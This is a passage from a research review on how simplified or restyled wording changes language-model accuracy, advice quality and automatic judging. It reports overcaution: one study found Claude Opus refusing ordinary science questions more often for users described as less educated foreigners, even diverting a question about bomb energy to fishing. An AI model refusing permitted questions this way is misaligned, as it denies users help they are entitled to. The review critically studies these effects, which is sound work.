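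Cochrane's rewrites were also the easiest to read, so its result alone doesn't show whether the effect came from plainer wording or lost meaning. Medeasi and SimplifyText are a better comparison because their rewrites were equally easy to read, but 91.5% of Medeasi's passed the consistency check and only 73.9% of SimplifyText's did. Llama 3.1 8B lost 1.1 points of accuracy with Medeasi's rewrites and 14.4 with SimplifyText's. Across the six simplifiers other than DISSIM, the correlation between the consistency score and the change in accuracy was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.96 for GPT-4o-mini. These correlations suggest that lost meaning caused most of the largest falls, though they are based on only six simplifiers and Cochrane strongly influences both.

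Anschütz and colleagues reject lost meaning as a sufficient explanation. One of them, an expert in simple language, compared 216 pairs of original and simplified texts without knowing which system had simplified each one. The correct label was the same for both texts in 207 pairs (96%).

This check covered only 12 pairs for each simplifier on each dataset, too few to show that the worst simplifiers preserved the labels. Even if none of Cochrane's 12 financial sentences changed its label, the true rate of label changes could be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence), enough to account for the whole 20.6-point loss. The overall figure of 96% is also an average across good and bad simplifiers. If all nine changed labels came from one system, that system would have changed the labels of a quarter of its 36 texts.

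A rewrite can also get the facts wrong and keep the correct label by chance. In one of the paper's examples, a company's operating income rose 16%, from 600.3 to 696.4 million euros, but in the simplified version net profit had "more than doubled". The correct label is "positive" for both versions, but the same kind of mistake could easily make a neutral sentence positive.

Lost meaning explains the results less well for MILES, which replaces rare words with common ones and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. Although 96% of its rewrites passed the consistency check, all four language models lost between 4 and 9 points on the financial sentences. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3.1 70B correctly labelled a sentence saying that a plant "operates on full capacity" as neutral, but labelled it positive when a simplifier changed "operates" to "works".

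The change of verb adds no good news, so the example does show an effect of wording. But the case is borderline, since a plant at full capacity could reasonably count as positive. The experiment also had no neutral rewrite to show how often any other edit would change such an answer, and no rewrite in more formal language to show whether plain words do more harm than other unfamiliar ones. The researchers add that the models had probably been trained on these old datasets. If so, any change of wording could remove an advantage the models had only on the exact original text.

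DISSIM, which splits long sentences and is designed to leave the words unchanged, raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 8.0 points but lowered that of the 70B version by 7.1. Splitting sentences therefore doesn't have a consistent effect, even within one family of models.

### Gains in German

In German, simplification often helped. These are the results on Gnad10, a set of 1,028 news articles with nine possible topics, in percentage points:

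| Model | Accuracy on originals | DEplain | MILES | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 26.8 | +7.1* | +2.3* | +4.3* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8 | −5.6* | −3.7* | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.9 | +7.4* | −1.9 | +7.9* |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | −4.8* | +3.2* | +1.2 |

DEplain is a simplifier trained on German news. On both German datasets, GPT-4o-mini's rewrites raised topic accuracy in seven of eight cases, and three of those increases were significant.

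Models that had done badly on the originals gained the most. Llama 3.1 70B scored 17 points below a much smaller related model on Gnad10, which suggests that difficult German wasn't the main reason for its low score. It may, for example, have given answers that weren't on the list of topics. If a rewrite made such answers less common, accuracy would rise even if the model understood the article no better.

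DEplain's results support this doubt. DEplain raised the topic accuracy of Aya and Llama 3.1 70B on Gnad10, but on the other German dataset it lowered every model's headline score by 9 to 11 points, from only 15 to 17. Rewrites that lose so much of what a headline needs are unlikely to have made the news clearer. The Russian results are similar but rest on only 203 articles. Aya started at 32.0% and gained 14.3 points with GPT-4o-mini's rewrites, while GPT-4o-mini started at 68.0% and its score did not change significantly with any simplifier.

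### Are English models overfitted to standard prose?

Anschütz and colleagues suggest that one cause explains both the English losses and the German gains. Most models learn mainly from English, so they may be overfitted to its standard style, adapted so closely to it that they do worse on anything else. In languages with less training data, they would be less tied to one style and could benefit from easier text. This is a version of the view that models learn from their training data which prose to rely on.

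Their own experiment can test this explanation. Besides the four language models, they trained small DeBERTa classifiers, one on each English dataset as published and one on the same dataset after SimplifyText had rewritten it. If an unfamiliar style is the problem, training on that style should solve it. But on SimplifyText's versions of the AG News test stories, the classifier trained on simplified text was right 89.2% of the time and the one trained on the originals 92.9%. On the other two datasets, the two classifiers were within a percentage point of each other. The simplified texts had probably lost information that training could not restore.

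DeBERTa had already learned English from ordinary prose before this training. In *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, Velasco and Roque (2025), researchers at Samsung in the Philippines, instead trained models on simplified text from the start. They had Llama 3.1 8B simplify 2 billion tokens of educational web pages paragraph by paragraph. They then trained two sets of models, one on the original text and one on the simplified text, in six sizes from 28 million to 500 million parameters.

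After fine-tuning on seven standard language tasks, models pretrained on the original pages and models pretrained on the simplified ones performed almost equally. At the largest size, their average scores were 71.2 and 70.8 respectively, and the gap never exceeded 0.8 points at any size. The tasks use ordinary English, so the models pretrained only on simplified prose performed well on a style that was absent from their pretraining. This counts against the idea that pretraining on one style leaves a model unable to handle another, although the models could have adapted during fine-tuning.

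Without fine-tuning, models trained on the original pages had some advantage. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the largest models scored 41.0% after training on the originals and 34.0% after training on the simplified text. But on a grammar test, training on the simplified text gave slightly better results at all six model sizes. The models hadn't practised the style of the grammar questions either, so a mismatch of style can't easily explain the lower score on science questions. The models may just have learned fewer facts from the simplified pages, since those were about 14% shorter.

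A model can be worse at predicting text in a particular style without being much worse at using its content. In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, Velasco and Roque (2025) machine-translated English text into Indonesian and Tamil to create training data. Models of every size were worse at predicting text by native writers when the English had been simplified before translation. But on tasks such as judging sentiment, the difference was usually within one or two points and didn't consistently favour either kind of training.

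Neither experiment fully tests the overfitting explanation, because the researchers evaluated their models only on ordinary text. A full test would give original and simplified passages to both kinds of model. If overfitting is the cause, models trained on simplified text should do better on simplified passages than on the originals. If lost information is the cause, both kinds should do worse on the simplified passages.

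If models do need more practice with plain language, they seem able to get it without becoming worse at ordinary text. In *Beyond Repetition*, Roque and Velasco (2025) compared training twice on the same human-written pages with training on a mixture of those pages and simplified copies, each used once. The mixture raised the average score on five language tasks from 70.9 to 71.1 for a model with 124 million parameters, and from 73.9 to 75.7 for one with 256 million. These tests again used ordinary text, so the gain doesn't show that the models had learned to read plain language better.

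### Simplifying before translation

Simplification can help when the task depends on sentence structure more than on recognising a topic or tone. Ki and Carpuat (2025), in *Automatic Input Rewriting Improves Translation with Large Language Models*, tried 21 ways of rewriting English sentences before a 7-billion-parameter model translated them. Among the rewrites not designed for translation, simplification worked best. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, it raised the score from 0.898 to 0.907 for German, from 0.868 to 0.891 for Russian and from 0.794 to 0.802 for Chinese.

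Part of this gain may come from the scoring. The measure compares a translation with both a human translation and the English source, and for rewritten inputs it used the simplified sentence as the source. A translation can match an easier sentence more closely without being more faithful to the original. Scores on a second measure, which uses only the human translation, improved much less clearly.

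Rewrites that were easier to translate tended to preserve less of the meaning, with correlations between −0.48 and −0.66. Ki and Carpuat got better results by keeping a rewrite only if its translation scored higher than the original's on an automatic quality estimate. They used the rewrite for 70% to 78% of sentences, and this selection raised the scores to 0.922, 0.899 and 0.819. Simplifying every sentence would therefore have made some translations worse.

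### Evidence from newer models

No published experiment appears to have tested the leading models of 2026 on simplified passages with known correct labels. The language models in the 2025 experiment all date from 2024, so its numbers may not apply to current systems. The closest newer evidence comes from other kinds of rewriting.

In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL, decide whether a table or figure supported a claim from a scientific paper. Rewriting the claims for fluency and readability made no significant difference to nine of the models. Gemma 4 31B became slightly less accurate, and Kimi-VL improved on one of two measures. The rewrites were mild, though. One changed "reported alcohol use" to "reported consuming alcohol", which is no simpler.

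Cautious rewrites had a more consistent effect, making all 11 models more likely to answer that the evidence supported the claim, whether or not it did. This is partly reasonable, because a weaker claim is easier to support, but it also means a simplifier can affect a model's verdict by changing how certain a passage sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that newer models still make such changes when they paraphrase or simplify, and that a Claude 4.5 model distorted certainty more than GPT-5.4-nano did.

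The closest test of plain wording is *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), in which models rewrote consumer complaints about US financial companies in 36 styles meant to imitate writers of different ages, places, levels of education and social status. GPT-5-mini and two other systems then decided whether each complaint deserved money, some other remedy or nothing. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. The systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to changes in relevant facts than to changes in style.

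Priest also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite complaints in one plain, neutral style before it made its decisions. This removed 94% of the small gap in outcomes between styles associated with more and less education, while the model's response to relevant facts stayed at 96% to 102% of its earlier strength. But individual decisions didn't become more stable, and the same rewriting step reversed two of the gaps in another system. The complaints had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the plain versions led to better decisions.

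## How the wording of a question changes the answer

People who need the same information may ask a chatbot for it in a careful paragraph or a hurried line full of typos. Early research looked for the wording that makes a model perform best. Newer experiments test whether people who write differently get equally good answers.

### Predictable prompts

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* that an instruction works better the more predictable it is to the model, because similar phrases appeared more often in its training data. They wrote a few instructions for each of nine tasks, then used GPT-3 and machine translation to produce about 90 to 180 versions per task. They measured each version's perplexity and how well it worked on about 1,000 examples. They tested Bloom and three sizes of OPT, which are open models not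 specifically trained to follow instructions.

Models usually did better on prompts with lower perplexity. When the largest OPT model sorted AG News stories by topic, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77. The correlation was negative on five of seven classification tasks for this model and on all seven for Bloom, though it was often weak.

Gonen and colleagues then took the three most predictable versions for each of these tasks. On average, these versions beat the hand-written instructions by 1.8 percentage points with OPT and 2.3 with Bloom. Much of this gain came from one news dataset, Newspop, where both models improved by about 10 points. Across the other six tasks, the average gain was 0.3 points for OPT and 1.0 for Bloom, though Bloom lost 12.5 points on AG News.

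Some instructions may have worked better because they made the expected answer clearer, rather than because their wording was more predictable. On AG News, the OPT model was right 40.9% of the time when the instruction was "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% when it was "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" A list of possible labels followed, and the second instruction makes it clearer that the answer should be one of them. Translation prompts with quotation marks around the words had lower perplexity and worked better, perhaps because an opening quotation mark shows the model where the answer should start. Among the prompts with quotation marks, OPT's correlations between perplexity and performance were weaker, between −0.28 and −0.38, compared with −0.44 to −0.48 for all translation prompts.

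*Adam's Law* (2026) proposes a related rule of choosing the paraphrase with the most common words. It scores a sentence by the geometric mean of its words' frequencies in a large text collection. Word order doesn't affect the score, so a sentence made of common words scores high even if they appear in an unpredictable order.

### Asking for advice at four reading levels

The most detailed experiment on how people write is *Disentangling Writing-Style Bias in LLMs*, an anonymous manuscript from 2026. The researchers wrote ten requests for advice on graduate schools, each from an applicant with fixed grades and experience. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote them at three other reading levels. The computer science applicant's request began as follows:

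| Level | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Opening words | Average length of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 4–6 | "I want to get a master's degree" | 115 words |
| Casual | 7–9 | "I'm looking to get a master's degree" | 118 words |
| Educated (original) | 10–12 | "I'm interested in pursuing a master's degree" | 117 words |
| Highly formal | 13–20 | "I find myself contemplating the pursuit of a master's degree" | 162 words |

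If a rewrite missed its target grade, Claude received the attempt with its measured grade and tried again, up to 20 times. GPT-5.4 mini then checked the rewrites and rejected any that changed the facts about the applicant or the question.

A program also put typos in 0%, 5%, 12% or 20% of the eligible words in the prompts, and replaced none, two to three, or five to seven words with common confusions, such as "could of" for "could have". With three ways of framing the request, this produced 1,440 prompts. Four of the cheaper models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Mistral Small) answered each prompt three times, giving 17,275 usable answers.

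The researchers counted the words and the schools named in each answer and scored the schools' prestige from a ranking. GPT-5.4 nano rated specificity, encouragement and respect from 1 to 5 without seeing the prompt. The table gives the estimated change from the simplest to the most formal prompts, averaged over the four models:

| Measure | Unadjusted | Adjusted for prompt length |
|---|---|---|
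| Schools named | +0.8 | −1.3 |
| Words in the answer | +66 | +24 |
| Specificity (1 to 5) | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| Prestige of the schools (up to 100) | −0.7 | +1.1 |

The manuscript's main finding is that formal prompts lead to longer answers that name fewer schools and are less specific. But the sign for schools depends on the adjustment. The most formal prompts were about 40% longer than the others, and longer prompts tended to get answers with more schools. The regression separates the two effects. Per reading level, it gives

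unadjusted change = change at a fixed length + (extra words × schools per extra word)

0.27 = −0.44 + (14 × 0.051)

A straight line fitted to the four averages has prompt length rising by about 14 words per level of formality. Combined with that estimate, the published slopes imply one more school for every 20 words of prompt. The three steps from simple to highly formal add 0.8 schools before adjusting for prompt length, but remove 1.3 after adjusting for it.

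The loss of 1.3 schools is therefore an estimate for formal prompts as short as the plain ones. The actual formal prompts got slightly more schools. Adjusting for length is a reasonable way to isolate formality, but here it requires a good deal of extrapolation, because no prompt at the three lower levels was longer than 135 words and most of the formal prompts had no plain prompt of similar length. The regression also does not account for the applicant's subject, which could affect both the length of the prompt and the number of schools. A comparison of only the first three levels would hardly need a length adjustment, but the manuscript reports only slopes across all four.

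The averages also hide large differences between the models. These are the changes per reading level:

| Model | Schools, unadjusted | Schools, adjusted | Words, adjusted | Specificity, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | +1.17 | −0.21 | −1.4 | −0.16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.11 | −0.45 | −1.3 | −0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | +0.17 | −0.35 | +8.3 | −0.10 |
| Mistral Small | −0.34 | −0.76 | +26 | −0.05 |

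Most of the 24 extra words come from Mistral. The loss of schools for GPT-5.4 mini was not statistically significant after the adjustment. The drop in specificity is the most consistent result, since it remains in all four models after the adjustment.

Even this result rests on only ten highly formal texts, one per applicant, so it is less certain than the very low p-values from thousands of answers suggest. Some of those texts also changed the request. The computer science applicant originally asked how programs' research strengths would affect the chances of admission, but the formal version asked about "research strengths and institutional priorities". A model that also has to discuss institutional priorities may write more and name fewer schools for that reason.

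Errors in an applicant's question instead made the answers shorter and slightly warmer. The heaviest typos shortened answers by 27 words and raised the encouragement rating by 0.08 points, while the most frequent word confusions shortened them by 13 words and raised the rating by 0.06 points. Neither type of error significantly changed the number of schools recommended, their prestige or the specificity of the advice.

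### Questions with one correct answer

The same manuscript tested the four models on benchmarks, where a change in wording can make an answer wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote 100 school science questions from ARC-Challenge, 100 arithmetic problems from GSM8K and 150 questions from HotpotQA, which supplies paragraphs containing the answer. Averaging the published accuracies of the four models gives these percentages:

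| Benchmark | Simple | Casual | Educated | Highly formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 93.3 | 93.8 | 94.7 | 92.2 |
| GSM8K | 97.5 | 98.6 | 96.1 | 97.6 |
| HotpotQA | 73.8 | 74.2 | 73.6 | 73.5 |

Average accuracy differed by less than 3 points between any two levels. The researchers conclude that moderate complexity works best when the question itself contains the reasoning, as in ARC-Challenge and GSM8K. They suggest that very simple wording leaves too much unsaid and that very formal wording adds clutter.

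The GSM8K results don't fit this explanation well, because the best level (casual) is next to the worst (educated). Each level had one version of each of 100 questions, so a gap of 2.5 points is two or three questions. All four models scored lowest at the educated level, which could happen if a few of those rewrites were ambiguous.

The researchers also used GPT-5.4 mini to check all four versions of each benchmark question for added hints, missing information and changed facts, and they dropped the question if any version failed. Only 13% of the HotpotQA questions, 14% of the ARC-Challenge questions and 18% of the GSM8K questions passed. These are probably the easiest questions to reword, so other questions might show larger effects. More capable models might show smaller effects, but the researchers didn't test any.

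### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, found a larger effect in 23 models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had Llama 3.3 70B make two versions of each benchmark item. One replaced words with synonyms, and the other kept the words but rearranged the sentence, for example from active to passive. The average losses were:

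| Benchmark | Synonyms | Rearranged sentences |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), points of accuracy | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage), points of overlap with the correct answer | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA (medical cases), points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract grasp of language. But some of the synonyms changed the content. In their example, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow has the correct answer "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory. The rewrite changed this to "Ladder of necessities", and changed a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". A student who knew the theory might also hesitate over these options. The prompt told the rewriting model to keep technical terms, but the paper doesn't report that any person checked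 whether it did.

On SQuAD, where the rewriting model had to leave the correct answer in the passage unchanged, synonyms did only slightly more harm than rearranged sentences. So the 7.72 points on MMLU probably include some damage to the questions as well as sensitivity to wording.

When questions were reworded, larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss) but less on the other two benchmarks. The MMLU pattern arises partly because Llama 3.2 1B had little accuracy to lose. It scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing among four options would achieve. The rewrites hardly changed the ranking of models on MMLU, but on SQuAD, replacing words with synonyms moved GPT-4.1 nano from eighth to twelfth.

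### Health questions in eight styles

Patients rarely write like exam questions. Rahman and Lybarger (2025), in *Evaluating Health Question Answering Under Readability-Controlled Style Perturbations*, therefore started with 350 real health questions from the website Reddit, each with an expert's answer. GPT-4o rewrote every question in eight styles, and ten open models answered all the versions. GPT-4o then graded the answers against the expert's. The table gives the correctness scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the best model in each of four groups:

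| Style of question | DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 32B | Phi-4 | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Elementary school | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Middle school | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| High school | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Graduate school | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Informal | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
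| Formal | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Layperson | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Medical expert | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.07 |

Every style lowered the scores, which suggests that rewriting itself did some of the harm. In the paper's sample question, the elementary-school version cut the text from 364 words to 96. The original said that surgeons had reattached the mother's left foot after an accident severed it, but the rewrite said only that she "hurt her foot and leg". Annotators who checked 120 rewrites found that 87% fully preserved the meaning and another 12.5% partly did. The study didn't include a neutral rewrite, so its results don't show how much of the drop came from lost details.

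Comparing the rewritten styles with one another is fairer. Averaged over all four grading criteria, all ten models did worse with the graduate, formal and expert styles than with the elementary, informal and layperson styles. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that predictable questions get better answers, since textbook wording was the most predictable of the four styles that Mishra and colleagues measured. But Rahman and Lybarger didn't measure perplexity, and expert jargon may be less predictable than a textbook.

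The grading may also have put technical questions at a disadvantage. The judge compared every new answer with the expert's answer to the original question, so an answer that gave a doctor more technical detail could look less correct because it was less similar to the expert's. GPT-4o's scores also agreed only modestly with those of medical students (a correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.47 among the students).

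### Wording and stated identity

A model may respond to what a question's wording reveals about the writer rather than to the wording itself. An experiment can separate these effects by stating who the user is and leaving the question unchanged.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. In the main experiment, the biographies differed in dialect as well as education. The biography of a less educated Texan, for example, included the line "I didn't get much schoolin'". Any effect could therefore come from the stated education or from the dialect.

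A smaller test used pairs of biographies with very similar language and identical hobbies, so that only the level of education differed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on SciQ, a set of science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions:

| Biography | GPT-4, SciQ | GPT-4, TruthfulQA | Claude Opus, SciQ | Claude Opus, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 81.0 | 95.6 | 78.2 |
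| US, more education | 95.4 | 79.9 | 94.1 | 76.5 |
| US, less education | 96.2 | 79.1 | 91.7 | 74.1 |
| Iran, more education | 96.0 | 80.4 | 94.8 | 77.4 |
| Iran, less education | 95.4 | 80.2 | 69.3 | 66.2 |

GPT-4's accuracy didn't change significantly. Claude Opus did slightly worse for the less educated American and far worse for the less educated Iranian. Stated identity can therefore change a model's answers even when the wording hardly differs. Llama 3 8B was less accurate on SciQ with any biography than with none, and its accuracy was lower for the more educated American (67.4%) than for the less educated one (74.3%).

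Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals, which counted as incorrect answers. In the main experiment, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Without a biography, it answered "nuclear" when asked which type of bomb releases much more of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do. When the biography described a less educated Russian, it refused to answer and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead.

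These models date from 2024 or earlier, and few people introduce themselves before asking a science question. But chatbots that remember earlier conversations may have similar information about a user. In Priest's 2026 experiment with consumer complaints, which included no biographies, complaints written in styles associated with more or less education led to only slightly different outcomes.

Models' guesses about education are also unlikely to explain the results on graduate-school advice, because every prompt stated the applicant's grades and academic background. A direct test would state in the prompt that the user is a professor or a school leaver, and have each ask the same question in both plain and formal language. If models use wording mainly to guess a user's education, wording should affect their answers less when the prompt states that education.

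### Proper adaptation or worse help

People who write differently sometimes need different answers. A good doctor explains an operation more simply to a patient than to a colleague. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors in India edited a model's answers to questions from cataract patients. They found the answers mostly accurate but too long and textbook-like, so they made them more direct. They also corrected some instructions, such as fasting advice that applied to general anaesthesia but not to the local anaesthesia their patients would have.

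A model can adapt an answer's vocabulary, length, tone and amount of background to the reader. But a patient's fasting instructions should depend on the anaesthetic and stay the same however the patient phrases the question. A different answer is worse if it leaves out or changes something the user needs when nothing in the user's situation justifies it.

Rahman and Lybarger also graded adaptation, which they called "linguistic adaptability". Models scored lower on it for most rewritten styles, and the four models above dropped by 0.08 to 0.13 on graduate-level questions. By this standard, a model that gives everyone the same textbook answer also fails some users, even if the answer is factually correct.

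A slightly warmer reply to a message full of typos is a harmless adaptation if the advice stays the same. But Claude's lower accuracy for less educated users means they get worse help, since a science question has the same correct answer for everyone.

The lists of graduate schools are harder to judge. A shorter list can be better if its schools suit the applicant, and neither the number of schools nor their prestige measures that. Less specific advice is more worrying, because writing formally doesn't suggest that an applicant wants vaguer advice. Admissions advisers could settle the matter by comparing the recommendations without seeing how the applicant had written.

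In *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ten doctors and five models decided whether patients could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o rewrote the cases to change or remove the patient's gender or, for some cases, to make the tone more colourful or more uncertain. The decision that most of the doctors reached on the original case counted as correct.

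On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the doctors 90.5%. Rewriting the cases in a more colourful tone lowered accuracy by 10.1 points for GPT-4o and 15.9 points for Qwen2.5 32B. Most of the models were also more likely than the doctors to recommend unnecessary care, and the rewrites often made this worse.

A rewrite may alter the symptoms or how sure the patient seems of them, so a model can be right to change its decision. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the doctors' majority decision stayed the same after the rewrite. Averaged over all four kinds of rewrite, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5 lost 13.0, which is evidence that the models gave worse help and weren't just adapting to changed cases.

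Doctors could still have noticed a difference too small to change their decision, and the experiment had no neutral paraphrase for comparison. When Yang and colleagues added that control to an earlier experiment of this kind, only the effects of expressive language remained. Uncertain wording is harder to judge, because a patient who is unsure whether a swelling has grown gives the model weaker evidence. The model may then be right to be more cautious, even if the symptoms are the same.

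## When an automatic judge prefers one wording, is it mistaken?

A grader who gives the clearer of two answers a higher mark may be grading correctly, because clarity is part of what makes an answer good. An automatic judge's preference for one wording is therefore not an error in itself, but it becomes one if good wording offsets bad content in the judge's scores, or if the judge favors wording that the intended readers don't find better. Testing for the first error requires texts with known faults, while the second can be found by comparing the judge's preferences with those of human readers.

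### What human experts reward

Human experts give better-written work higher marks. In *Writing Matters* (2022), Feld, Lines and Ross had 30 economists judge the academic quality of papers by PhD students. Each economist judged five papers in their original version and five others after language editing. A separate group of writing experts found the edited versions 0.53 standard deviations easier to read. The economists rated the edited versions 0.2 standard deviations better overall and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference. A model that gives clear writing a similar advantage is consistent with expert practice.

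Some automatic judges seem to reward prose that is harder to read. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) compared ChatGPT's scores for published articles with those of the experts in REF 2021, the UK's national assessment of university research. Across 500 articles in clinical medicine, both tended to give higher scores to articles with a higher Flesch-Kincaid grade, which indicates harder text, but the correlation was stronger for ChatGPT (0.33) than for the experts (0.12).

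These correlations compare different texts, so they can't show what caused the higher scores. Random variation in the experts' scores would weaken their correlation, but it could explain the whole gap only if it made up at least 86% of the variation in those scores.

Human preferences aren't always a good standard either. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that human reviewers rate the same abstract lower when its English sounds non-native. The six language models they tested as reviewers showed no significant preference of this kind, so on this point the models may have been fairer than people.

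A judge can also agree well with people overall and still respond too strongly to wording. On the original conference papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores slightly better than the reviewers' scores agreed with one another. Yet when it judged a confident and a cautious version of each paper, it accepted only the confident version for 21.0% of the papers and only the cautious version for 2.8%.

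### Research ideas with known flaws

Ji and colleagues built SciStyleBench to test whether style outweighs substance. They took 600 research ideas from conference papers and used DeepSeek-V3 to produce 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, such as by making the idea verbose, overconfident or full of claims about its novelty. Others changed the substance by adding information ("enriched"), removing supporting detail ("hollow") or introducing a logical weakness ("flawed"). Mixed versions changed both, such as by presenting a flawed idea in confident language.

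The judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. They did this once without any background literature, once with papers from the same field and once with papers retrieved for the particular idea. Ji and colleagues then calculated three measures:

- **Style Bias Index (SBI):** the average difference, ignoring its direction, between the scores of a restyled version and a neutral paraphrase. Lower is better.
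- **Substance Recognition Rate (SRR):** how often the judge scores the version with better substance higher, for example a plain idea above its flawed version.
- **Adversarial Win Rate (AWR):** how often the judge scores a sound idea in plain language above a weak one in persuasive language.

Four general-purpose models (two sizes of Qwen3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2) averaged 0.566 on SBI, 0.504 on SRR and 0.554 on AWR. SRR and AWR count ties as failures, so a judge could score 0.5 by getting half of the pairs right and giving equal scores in the rest. A score near 0.5 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the judge is guessing. Llama also did far worse than the others, and without it the averages are 0.62 for SRR and 0.70 for AWR.

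The judges in *Style Wins, Substance Loses* seem to have more trouble giving weak ideas lower scores, however they are written, than resisting persuasive language. Despite the paper's title, these figures don't show that style beats substance. If persuasive language could make up for a weak idea, judges should do worse when the weak idea has it, but AWR was higher than SRR in nine of the 12 combinations of judge and setting. The two measures use different pairs, so persuasive language might still have had some effect.

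The SBI also overstates how much of the judges' response to style is mistaken. It ignores the direction of score differences, so random variation in a judge's scores raises it as much as a real preference does. The largest differences were in the clarity scores (1.185), and a judge should respond to wording when scoring clarity. If all five qualities count equally, the other four average about 0.41.

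Some of the style changes also affected content. Annotators compared 40 pairs for each of six kinds of rewrite. They found the same substance in 97.5% of paraphrases, but in only 87.5% of the versions that combined a grand vision with claims of novelty and practical value. They judged the scientific quality unchanged in 82.5% of those versions, so the automatic judge may sometimes have been right to score a version differently from its original.

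Style still affected which ideas ranked highest. Restyling all 600 ideas in the same way changed 4.6% of the top five on average and 15.9% of the top 30. A laboratory that pursued the top 30 would therefore replace about five of them, though scoring the ideas again would probably change some of the 30 even without restyling.

### Papers that a model wrote or polished

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference in which a model reviewed papers by people and by other models. The researchers took 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR and had DeepSeek models write 100 more from the same keywords. DeepSeek-R1 then did all the reviewing. The model-written papers averaged 6.21 out of 10 and the human-written ones 5.94. In pairs with the same keywords, the model's paper scored higher 66% of the time and the human's 26%. GPT-4o and a Gemini 2.5 model also scored the model-written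 papers higher in a smaller test, so the preference wasn't limited to DeepSeek.

To save time, the models had predicted their experimental results instead of running the experiments. The reviewer accepted 78% of the model-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. This is a serious failure to judge substance, although a reader may be unable to tell from the text that nobody ran the experiments.

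Thirteen people with graduate-level training in computer science then compared the 15 pairs in which the model's paper had the largest lead. Two of them judged each pair without knowing who or what had written the papers. They preferred the human-written paper in 17 of the 30 judgements and the model-written one in ten, with three ties. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 about a quarter of the time, so the result is too weak to show that people prefer human-written papers, though it does show that they didn't share the automatic reviewer's preference in these pairs. The reviewer was most likely to be wrong in the pairs with the largest lead, so its preferences may match people's better in the other 85 pairs.

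Li and colleagues looked for the cause in features of the writing. The last column gives each feature's correlation with the review score across all 200 papers:

| Feature | Human-written | Model-written | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per paper | 5,548 | 4,615 | −0.19 |
| Words per sentence | 11.8 | 9.3 | −0.14 |
| Different words as a share of all words | 0.26 | 0.43 | +0.28 |
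| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 11.5 | 13.3 | +0.19 |
| Ratio of subordinate clauses | 0.033 | 0.023 | −0.27 |

Papers with shorter sentences and fewer subordinate clauses, which usually make text easier to read, scored higher. But so did papers with a higher Flesch-Kincaid grade, which indicates harder text. The model-written papers had shorter sentences, so their higher grade must come from longer words. The formula implies about 0.23 more syllables per word. The reviewer's preference therefore fits compact sentences full of long and varied words, rather than easy or hard text in general.

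Even that description may not identify the cause. Models wrote half of the 200 papers, and those papers scored higher on average, so any feature that differed between the two groups would tend to correlate with the score. Vocabulary and length are also related, because a longer paper repeats more of its words.

Polishing the human-written papers is a better test of wording. A model rephrased them paragraph by paragraph, with instructions to keep the content. With 40% of the text polished, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the acceptance threshold of 6. Vocabulary, length and Flesch-Kincaid grade moved towards the values for model-written papers, but sentence structure didn't, so the gain can't be explained by a drop in subordinate clauses.

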